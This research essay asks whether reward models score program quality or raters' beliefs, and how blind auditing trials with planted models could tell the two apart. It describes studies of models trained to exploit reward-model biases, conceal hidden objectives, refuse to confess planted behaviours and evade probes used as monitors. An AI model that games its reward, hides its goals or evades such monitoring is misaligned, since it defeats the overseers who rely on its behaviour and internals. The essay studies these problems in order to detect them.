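A score that responds to style could still track quality. Suppose 80% of programs with clear explanations work, but only 60% of those with unclear ones. A network that can't judge the code should then use the explanation, and its estimate q should differ by 20 percentage points between the two. If it finds evidence of a bug that is 99 times as likely in a broken program as in a working one, the estimates fall to 3.9% and 1.5%, a difference of only 2.4 points. People who say they aren't sure are probably wrong more often, so some of the 22.6-point penalty for hedging could also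 be a reasonable inference, although a penalty that makes a model prefer an answer it would otherwise rank lower seems too large.

The quality hypothesis thus predicts that style matters most where the network can't judge the program, while the rater-belief hypothesis predicts that it matters most where raters can't. For bugs that the network detects and raters miss, style should therefore have little effect on a score that follows q and a large effect on one that follows b. (This assumes that the score rises in proportion to the probability. If it followed the log-odds instead, clear style would add 0.98 to it in both of the cases above.)

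A reward model could be predicting rater belief even if persuasiveness has no effect on its scores, because careful raters run the tests and ignore the prose. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we start at 20% for the hypothesis that the score follows quality, and find that persuasiveness has almost no effect, a result with a probability of 0.6 under that hypothesis. If the raters were easily persuaded, the result might have a probability of only 0.05 under the rater-belief hypothesis, and the quality hypothesis would rise to 75%. If they were careful, that probability might be 0.5, and the quality hypothesis would rise only to 23%.

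Researchers should therefore show the same four outputs to the raters, or to people like them, and calculate the same effects for their verdicts. If the raters turn out to be careful, a better test would use mistakes that come from gaps in their knowledge.

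## Trials on models whose target is known

The examples so far have used invented probabilities, such as 0.8 and 0.1 for the effect of changing a correctness state. Researchers could measure these probabilities by trying a method on planted test models, which they have trained to track or hide something. Suppose a method gives the result "rater belief" for 16 of 20 reward models that track rater belief and for 2 of 20 that track quality. That result then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which tells us roughly how much to trust it on a similar reward model whose target is unknown.

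### What a fair trial needs

The investigators should not know which models have the planted property, because someone who knows can keep trying layers, tokens and features until one gives the expected result. The trial should also include control models without the property, so that false alarms can be counted. A method that flags every model will catch every planted property, but its likelihood ratio is 1, and only the false alarms on control models can reveal this. Another group should attempt the same task without access to internals, because well-chosen questions may work just as well and take less work.

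The organisers also need to check that the planting worked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or agreement with mistaken users, and trained them not to confess. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these models against an unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so a method that finds no hidden behaviour in one of the other six may be correct.

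### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known blind trial. The audited model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant that receives scores from a reward model, not a reward model itself.

The researchers trained the assistant to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even where users would not want it. They first trained it on AI-written documents about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases. It began to exploit the other five as well, along with new ones described in news articles in its prompt, so it had learned more than the 47 behaviors it was rewarded for. Versions that never saw the documents exploited these unrewarded biases much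 less. The researchers also trained the assistant to hide its objective.

Four teams then investigated the assistant without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd habit to the reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | What led to the biases | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | a sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
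| 2 | weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | prefilled answers, then a feature | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | queries only | not found | over 70 |

The three successful teams solved the game by finding the fictional documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text they received. Team 4 had neither the data nor the internals, so its failure alone doesn't show which it needed. But Team 3 had the weights and succeeded by only querying the model in practice, which suggests that the data mattered more. Team 1's speed is also weak evidence, because Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organisers split after one member solved the game in 90 minutes.

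That researcher had given the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and looked through almost 200 of the most active features before finding one that responds to text about reward-model biases. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the fictional documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success doesn't show that the feature revealed anything hidden in the model.

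In follow-up tests that were not blind, the sparse autoencoder did better than the search. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, features for reward-model biases were active, but searching the data for similar recipes usually failed to find the documents. Two of these features were active on more than 90% of the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Changing the features also affected the behaviour, but for some biases, strengthening the features made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers could not explain why.

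The game had blind investigators and a team without access to the model's internals, but no control model. All the teams knew there was something to find, and some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers that the model tended to add to its answers. Including an ordinary model in the trial would have shown how often such false leads end up in a final report.

The result is still relevant to reward models because it shows that a network can represent its evaluator's mistakes and act on them. A reward model that predicts rater belief would have to do something similar. But this assistant had read documents that describe the mistakes, while a reward model has to infer them from raters' choices.

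### Secret words and other hidden facts

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 language models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data, so each model had to infer it. The table shows, for each method, the share of models whose secret word it found in at least one of ten attempts.

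| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Prefilling an answer after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

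The logit lens applies a language model's final prediction stage to activations from a middle layer to show which words they favour. It worked much better than direct questions, but reading the hints worked better still. The figures for five guesses are also generous, since ten attempts can produce up to 50 different words. Using the logit lens on a reward model would require the prediction stage of its base model, which may no longer fit the activations after reward training.

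*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to two other secrets: the user's gender and an encoded instruction in the prompt. On ordinary prompts, information from the activations helped the auditor, a small language model, in most settings. The same kind of information from the base model, before the secret was planted, mostly didn't help. This is a good control because it shows that the signal came from the planted secret, not the tool.

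When the models were asked directly about the secret, prefilling succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. Using activations helped less, and hardly at all for the secret words. According to the researchers, a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. Investigators of a reward model should likewise look for a correctness signal on outputs where correctness would be useful for computing the score.

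In every trial, the auditor knew that the model had a secret and what kind it was, so neither study measured how often these methods indicate a secret in a model that has none.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that questioning a model worked better than examining its internals. Their investigator, an AI agent, identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access. The best tool that used no internals, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training against confession. The agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right, so wrong guesses carried no penalty, though they could still mislead the investigation. Adding a direction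 for honesty to the activations often made models report faults they did not have, and success fell to 22.3%.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tests a newer tool on the assistant from the auditing game. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation h, and the other reconstructs the activation as ĥ from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², which rewards descriptions that preserve what the activation contains.

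The researchers trained the tool on generic text, without the fictional documents, and gave it to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of runs without access to the assistant's training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability methods. Sparse autoencoders did not help reliably, and in earlier work they had helped only if their training data included the fictional documents. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained those documents, searching worked well and the tool added nothing. When it could also search data from later training stages, it mostly searched that later data instead, and the tool raised its success rate.

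This is the best evidence so far that internals can reveal a planted objective that questioning misses, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The copy that writes the descriptions started from the planted model, so its own weights contained information about the fictional study. It may have supplied some of this itself instead of reading it from the activations.
- The grader was a language model. The researchers changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from internals, after finding that it had undervalued such evidence.
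- The tool invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than single claims.
- A version trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

In another experiment, the researchers did estimate a false-alarm rate. When they used the tool to detect whether a model suspected it was being tested, the tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing tests. The game itself again had no control model.

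A reward model produces a score instead of text, so the copy that writes the descriptions would probably have to start from the base model. That would remove the first concern, but it might make the copy worse at describing what reward training added.

### Two reward models from one base

A direct trial would train two reward models, one on true labels and the other on labels from a simulated rater with known blind spots. Both should start from the same base model, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base, and investigators might otherwise detect only those inherited differences. When rating programs, the simulated rater could run a full set of tests on each one but ignore failures on inputs with equal values whenever the explanation has a tidy walk-through. Random mistakes would not be a good substitute, because *Detecting Label Errors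 by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that models' robustness to them does not carry over to human errors.

Ideally, the reward models would train only on pairs where the true labels and the rater's labels agree, as in Theorem 5.2, where training gives no reason to prefer one target over the other. But the two training sets would then be identical. The reward models could differ only by chance, for example because of the order of the data, and investigators would have no difference in target to find. At least two changes to the design could solve this problem.

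One option is to train two reward models with a planted difference and hide it from the investigators. Both models could train on the same 95,000 pairs where their labels agree, plus 5,000 where they disagree, with each model learning from its own labels. The investigators would receive the weights and only the 95,000 agreed pairs. Nobody could score persuasive but buggy programs until the investigators had submitted their reports, because the scores would reveal each model's target through its behaviour, and that test isn't available for outputs that people can't check. The organisers would then score such programs with both models and compare the results with the reports.

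Alternatively, researchers could train 20 reward models on the same agreed pairs, varying only the random seed, and ask investigators to predict which ones will give high scores to persuasive buggy programs. This would also show how often training produces a model that follows the rater, which Theorem 5.2 leaves open. However, if all 20 models scored these programs alike, investigators would have no differences to predict.

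The planted version needs several pairs of reward models, because a guess about a single pair has a 50% chance of being right. With ten pairs, someone guessing would identify the rater-trained model in nine or more at most 1.1% of the time. The simulated raters' blind spots should differ across pairs, so that the trial tests the method on more than one kind of mistake. Another ten pairs, with both models trained on true labels, would show how often investigators raise false alarms, provided they may answer "no difference".

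A second group should receive only the scores on the agreed pairs. This group might do better than expected, because labelling errors can affect the size of the scores. When Wu swapped labels at random, the chosen output's average lead in score halved with 16% of labels swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy fell much less. If a reward model learned its rater's blind spots only partly, its leads might shrink too, and investigators could identify it by those smaller leads without learning anything about its target. Rescaling both models' scores to the same spread would remove the simplest version of this clue.

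### The closest existing experiments

No published study appears to have run this trial. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer et al., 2023) came close to its final step. It tested how reward models generalise across 69 changes between training and test data, and found that by default the models favoured outputs resembling internet text rather than learning to evaluate instruction-following. Methods that used internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to distinguish instruction-following from other behaviours. The study did not include blind investigators trying to identify what a model had learned.

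*HumanDec* (2026) made the paired comparison with image classifiers, training some on people's choices and others on correct labels, then testing them on images from new sources. Where a person had made a mistake, the model trained on choices gave the same wrong answer 2.15 to 2.71 percentage points more often than the model trained on correct labels. Human errors therefore transfer, but the effect is small. On one of the image sets, the models trained on correct labels predicted people's choices better overall in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. If reward models behave similarly, the two may be too alike to tell apart unless the simulated rater has large blind spots.

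The weak-to-strong experiments that Burns and colleagues began in 2023 already use suitable pairs of models. They compare a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels with the same strong model trained on true labels. But they usually report accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the weaker supervisor's errors the student copied. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that improves from 60% to 75% accuracy after learning from a supervisor with 70%. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor makes 300 errors and the trained student makes 250. They would share about 75 errors if their mistakes were unrelated, but the student could also have copied all 250 of its errors from the supervisor.

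The paper attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, where the student already knows some of what the supervisor gets wrong. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows how this can work in a simple mathematical model. The student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for harder features that the supervisor can't capture. Similarly, a reward model might learn from raters that working programs are better, and use what it learned in pretraining to detect bugs the raters missed.

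This complicates the paired trial, because a reward model trained on the simulated rater's labels might track quality anyway. An investigator who reports that it does would then be right, so the organisers should grade the reports against how each model scores the held-back programs, not against the labels it learned from. Counting how many of the rater's errors each model repeats would also be useful, because Li and Cai show that the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine what a student inherits.

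### Are planted properties easier to find?

Training a model to have a known target probably makes most of the methods tested so far look more effective than they would be on other models. In an earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models only on conversations about the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the word and made the methods that read internals unrealistically effective. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated data.

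The type of training data also matters. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, average success was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The assistant in the auditing game is the kind that is easier to audit. In a comment on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one of the researchers agrees that the documents were plausibly important for all of the auditing techniques. Given an empty prompt, the assistant wrote about the biases 2.4% of the time, which the researcher attributes entirely to how the documents entered its training.

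Sheshadri and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while behaviours that arise on their own may be spread more widely. A reward model could acquire its raters' blind spots through many small adjustments across a hundred thousand comparisons, leaving no single feature for investigators to find.

Planted models may be harder to test in one respect, though, because many of them, unlike ordinary reward models, have been trained to conceal the property. The paired trial would avoid both this concealment and the narrow fine-tuning, because its models would learn from ordinary comparisons. Researchers could also vary the share of pairs on which the labels disagree, say from 5% down to 0.5%, to find out when detection starts to fail.

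Some properties that nobody planted could also serve as tests. The older DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues examined favours long answers, and the four newer ones favour short answers. Investigators who don't know this could try to predict each model's preference from its internals. The models also differ in their base, size and training data, so a correct prediction might depend on one of those differences rather than on the length preference itself.

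## How far the evidence reaches beyond what people can check

The organisers of a trial know the answer, so they can tell the investigators whether they were right. But the reason for looking inside a reward model was to learn about outputs that nobody can check, such as a very large program. The outputs whose quality people can establish by some reliable means form the checkable range. A sceptic can argue that outside this range, internal evidence is no better than testing the score:

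1. Researchers call an internal variable "correctness" because it matches correctness in the checkable range.
2. A variable that matches correctness there may match something else on harder outputs.
3. To confirm the name on harder outputs, researchers would need to know which of them are correct.
4. Internal evidence therefore stops at the same limit as tests of the score.

### How strong the premises are

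Researchers name most variables by matching them to labels, but other evidence can also support a name, such as coherence tests, which need no labels, or the way the network computes the variable. If part of the network steps through a program and tracks its values, "correctness" is a better name for the result than it would be for a variable computed from the tone of the explanation.

There is good evidence that a variable can match truth on easy cases and fail on harder ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on true and false statements of increasing difficulty, mainly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close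 to 0, meaning it scored nearly all false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but someone testing only simple statements would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

Even in late layers, probes generalized poorly from easier to harder counting statements. A probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about truth that the first probe did not detect. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the failure. The largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters.

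Other probes have transferred better. Mallen and colleagues' probes still worked fairly well on harder questions. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a linear probe was trained on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. It did better than classifiers that used only the question's text on other sets of questions, but slightly worse on the original trivia. The second premise therefore holds as a claim about what may happen, but we can't tell from high accuracy in the checkable range whether it will.

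The third premise is too strong. Researchers can take a program that is too large to check and change one comparison so that it skips pairs of equal values. They still don't know whether the original works, but they can be fairly sure that the changed version is worse, so a variable that tracks correctness should fall. They can also record the variable's value for the original program now and wait to see whether the program fails in use. However, both tests work on the reward model's score alone, so they extend the checkable range for both kinds of evidence without showing that internal evidence reaches any further. Inserted bugs are also limited to those somebody thought of, so they may not include the most worrying kind, which nobody would notice.

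### If the same mechanism runs on harder outputs

Knowing how something works can justify trusting it beyond the range in which people have tested it. Suppose a mercury thermometer has given correct readings between 0 and 100 °C. Those readings alone give no more reason to trust it at 150 °C than at −50 °C. But someone who knows that it relies on the steady expansion of liquid mercury can trust it at 150 °C and predict that it will fail at −50 °C, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C.

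Researchers would first identify the components in a reward model that compute correctness for short programs. They would then show that the same components perform the same computation on a large program, and that the score still depends on the result. They could do this without knowing whether the large program is correct.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental support. In one of its five tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether an item's price was between two amounts. The researchers used interventions to find the part of the activations that carries the comparison. For each new question, they copied this part into runs on questions the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the comparison predicts. If they did, the researchers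 predicted that the model's answer to the new question was right, without using the correct answer to that question.

The table gives the AUROC of three ways to predict whether the model's answer is right, before and after a change in the currency format.

| Method | Usual format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| swap test | 0.907 | **0.856** |
| ordinary probe on the last token | **0.955** | 0.627 |
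| model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the three on familiar questions, but after the change it was no better than the model's confidence. Across the five tasks, the swap test did best on 8 of 10 such changes. This is encouraging, but the changes affected only details such as language, phrasing and typing errors, so the results don't show what happens when the underlying problem gets harder.

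A network may switch to a different mechanism on harder problems. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, the truth of a statement could be read from the activations fairly early in the network when it was about two cities, but only in later layers when it was about five. They infer that the model checks two cities directly and counts only when there are more. The statements are worded almost identically, so the switch is visible only in the activations.

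A mechanism can also run on harder outputs but give wrong results. Suppose a network traces each step of a program correctly 99.9% of the time, and one error makes the final result wrong. It will get a 50-step program right about 95% of the time, but a 5,000-step program less than 1% of the time. The reply therefore assumes that the mechanism both runs on harder outputs and stays reliable on them. It also assumes that the score doesn't start to depend on something else, such as style, when the network's estimate of correctness becomes uncertain.

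### Raters weaker than the experimenters

Another reply is to create the problem artificially, as in the paired trial with a simulated rater. Experimenters could train a reward model on labels from students who have two minutes per program and can't run code, then use test suites to identify the wrong labels. If an internal method correctly predicts whether the score follows quality or the students' beliefs, they could then apply it to a reward model trained on experts' labels, whose mistakes nobody knows.

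This reply assumes that experts' mistakes resemble students' mistakes. But students may accept a bug because the explanation is tidy or because they are in a hurry, while experts may accept one because no human can keep the whole program in mind. A network's pretraining text also includes a great deal by people who know more than the students, so the network could have learned what the students miss. No one could have written such text about outputs that no person can check. Even if a correctness signal survives training on students' labels, there might therefore be none when the raters are the best available.

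Experimenters could test this assumption by repeating the study with better raters each time: students with two minutes, students with an hour, then professionals. If the method's success rate stayed at 90% throughout, we could be more confident that it would hold for even better raters. If it fell from 90% to 75% to 60%, we should expect the method to be of little use for experts.

Both replies make internal evidence more useful outside the checkable range, and a rough calculation shows by how much. In the earlier invented example, the quality hypothesis started at 20%, and an intervention with a likelihood ratio of 8 raised it to 67%. Suppose that this applies to programs people can check, and that there is a 50% chance that the same mechanism determines the score on programs they can't. If it doesn't, we return to 20%. The probability that the score follows quality on the uncheckable programs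 is then

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 20% ≈ 43%.

The sceptic in effect assumes that the evidence has no chance of carrying over to outputs people can't check. That seems too pessimistic if researchers have watched the mechanism run on harder programs, but about right if they have only a probe.

### One network, several explanations

People who talk about "the mechanism" assume that there is only one explanation to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in several ways, for example "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

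The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85 such parts, and could interpret each as a sequence of logical steps in 536 ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' variables would. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto neurons in 159 different ways. The first approach found more explanations in larger networks, with a median of 38 for two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 for five.

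In a reward model, the two candidate algorithms might be "estimate correctness, then score it" and "estimate the rater's belief, then score it". If both fit equally well, finding that one fits is little evidence that the model uses it. Méloux and colleagues note that large language models may not have this problem, though they think this still has to be shown. One of their results gives some hope, since networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model learns many more.

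#### Swaps that mislead

An intervention can also seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each program. The first is 1 if the program is correct and −1 if it has a bug, and the second measures how persuasive the explanation is. The score equals the second number. If both explanations have a persuasiveness of 0, a buggy program has activations (−1, 0), a correct one has (1, 0), and both score 0.

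A researcher now searches for a direction along which swapping the activations changes the score, and finds (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two axes. Moving the buggy program to the correct program's position along this direction adds (1, 1) to its activations:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The score rises from 0 to 1, and the direction also separates correct from buggy programs when the explanations are plain. It therefore works as both a probe and an intervention, even though the score doesn't depend on correctness. Copying all of the correct program's activations would show this, because the result is (1, 0) and the score stays at 0.

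In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such false mechanisms in real language models. They searched for a feature that would make a subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model of English works like this, but they still found an intervention with a strong effect. The intervention linked a direction that registers gender to an unrelated one that controls the verb.

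Their second example is more worrying because the proposed mechanism was plausible. In a Llama model that adds two-digit numbers, they looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. Swapping the variable they found changed the answers as expected. For 27 + 64, for example, the answer went from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. So the model could apparently add without the variable, although other parts may have compensated for its removal.

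Researchers disagree about which swaps of this kind are misleading. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention is unfaithful if it works through directions that normally have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may overlap with such directions, so using them isn't a fault in itself. *Parasite Features* focuses instead on whether the two linked directions are related when the network runs normally. That seems the better question for reward models, where a direction for correctness and one for persuasiveness may both affect the score on some outputs.

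#### Which mappings to allow

More flexible methods make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers who may use any mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. In experiments, they even found perfect matches in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence that introduced Juana and Kristi. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after training, which is a good reason to prefer them, but the false carry variable shows that they can mislead too.

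Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes explanations worthless. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody used to find the mapping. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical items or both contain different ones. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A contrived mapping gives us no reason to expect success on new inputs. The swap test by Huang and colleagues provides an example of an explanation that meets this requirement.

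This standard is particularly useful outside the checkable range, because researchers can test predictions about a score without knowing the output's quality. For example, an explanation might predict that a reward model will lower its score by 2 when someone inserts a certain bug into a 10,000-line program, but leave it unchanged when someone renames the variables. Researchers can test this by running the model. Such tests would eliminate many of the competing explanations, but they can't separate two that predict the same scores and describe the property the model tracks differently, one as "correct" and the other as "what an expert would believe correct". To separate those, researchers need outputs that experts misjudge, which nobody can identify outside the checkable range.

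### When the network has no matching concept

The network may not use the same concepts as people. People call a program correct if it does what the request asked. A network might have one variable for programs that look like working code, another for programs that would pass common tests, and none for correctness. A probe trained on human labels will then combine these variables in whatever way best fits the labels. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 outputs. Testing on held-out outputs rules out accidental fits, but not combinations that fit the labels throughout the range people can check.

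Poulis and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch for truth. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction that best separated true from false statements was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. People treat truth as a single concept, but the model seems to represent it differently depending on whether the prompt asks about it, at least for linear probes. A reward model usually reads an output without an explicit question, so researchers should be careful about using a truth direction found in a chatbot that was answering one.

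A more basic limit is that a network can't represent correctness that it can't compute. A reward model with 32 layers does a fixed amount of work for each token, so it can't in general trace a program that runs for a billion steps. Its own estimate, q, will then depend on weak evidence such as the style of the code. The quality hypothesis could still be true for such programs, but a developer would have little reason to trust the reward on them. The model in the ant experiment ran into the same limit on long paths.

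Internal evidence can at least show when a network has reached this limit. Suppose a very large program gets a high score, but the variable that separates correct from buggy programs in the checkable range stays near its neutral value. The score must then be coming from something else, so the developer has a reason to distrust it without knowing whether the program works. This is probably the most practical use of a correctness variable outside the checkable range, although it still assumes that the network hasn't started to represent correctness somewhere else.

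### What training does to the signal

Training an assistant on a reward model's scores changes which outputs the reward model receives. Suppose a correctness signal accepts every correct program and one in every 1,000 buggy programs. On requests where half of the assistant's programs work, 99.9% of the accepted programs are correct. On requests so hard that only one program in 10,000 works, the signal has the same error rate but accepts about ten buggy programs for every correct one, so only about 9% of the accepted programs are correct.

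Reinforcement learning can also raise the error rate. If q is too high for a certain kind of buggy program, an assistant that happens to write one gets a high score and becomes more likely to write others. The assistant's programs can get worse in this way even while the reward model's score follows q exactly. Researchers who validated a correctness variable on ordinary programs should therefore test it again on programs from the trained assistant. They can do this only where people can check the programs. Beyond that range, training still rewards outputs for which q is too high, but nobody can count the errors.

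Developers can also train a model directly on an internal signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using probes on a model's internal features to reward factually correct claims in tasks whose outputs take a lot of work to verify. What the model represents about a claim, as read by a probe, might be a better guide to its accuracy than a rater's judgment. But training rewards a high probe reading, which a model can achieve without making the claim more accurate.

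Results so far are mixed on whether models trained against a probe learn to evade it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which they did. In the paper's own experiments, on image classifiers and on language models with up to 32 billion parameters, training with internal signals greatly reduced unwanted behaviour such as flattery and cheating on tests, with little loss of ability. The original probe sometimes became much less accurate, but it usually remained reliable if training didn't directly adjust the activations to change its reading. Where it failed, a new linear probe could still recover the concept in most settings.

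These results are better than the earlier warnings suggested, but a new probe needs new labels. Developers can get these for outputs people can check, but the sceptic's argument then applies to the new probe as it did to the old one. An internal signal that developers have trained on is therefore weaker evidence than one they have only observed. It would be sensible to use some probes only for evaluation.

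Fel and colleagues also tried penalising models for relying on a concept rather than for representing it. This leaves the model free to keep the representation, which should make the concept easier to keep monitoring. In some of their experiments, however, the model satisfied the penalty by no longer representing the concept in a readable form, so developers have to check whether the concept is still readable.

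### How much trust each finding earns

The table ranks the main kinds of finding by how much evidence they provide about what the reward model's score tracks when people can't check the output. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Finding | Inside the checkable range | Outside it | Main weakness outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing correctness with rater belief held fixed moves the score, and the same mechanism runs on harder outputs | high | moderate | the mechanism may be less accurate there |
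| Training on raters' choices removed a correctness signal that the base model had | fairly high | moderate | the signal may exist in a form that probes miss |
| Changing correctness with rater belief held fixed moves the score, tested only on easy outputs | high | fairly low | another mechanism may take over |
| A method that did well in blind trials reports that the score follows quality | moderate | fairly low | the trial models may differ from the real one |
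| The score itself ranks plain correct programs above persuasive buggy ones | very high | low | the score may follow something else on harder outputs |
| A probe detects correctness better than the raters do | fairly low | low | the score may not use what the probe reads |
| A feature labelled "correct" contributes a lot to the score | low | very low | the label may be wrong, and contributions are a poor guide to causes |

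For programs that people can check, no method is better than testing the reward model's scores on programs whose correctness is known. A developer who cares only about such programs has little need for internal evidence. The test loses its advantage on programs that people can't check, because it doesn't show how the network arrived at its scores.

Evidence that a reward model can't judge correctness carries over better than evidence that it can. A network with no usable correctness signal for 50-line programs is unlikely to have one for 10,000-line programs of the same kind, but a network that judges the short programs well may easily fail on the long ones. If the developer has since trained the reward model further or used it to train an assistant, every rating in the table should drop until someone repeats the tests on the new model or the assistant's new outputs.
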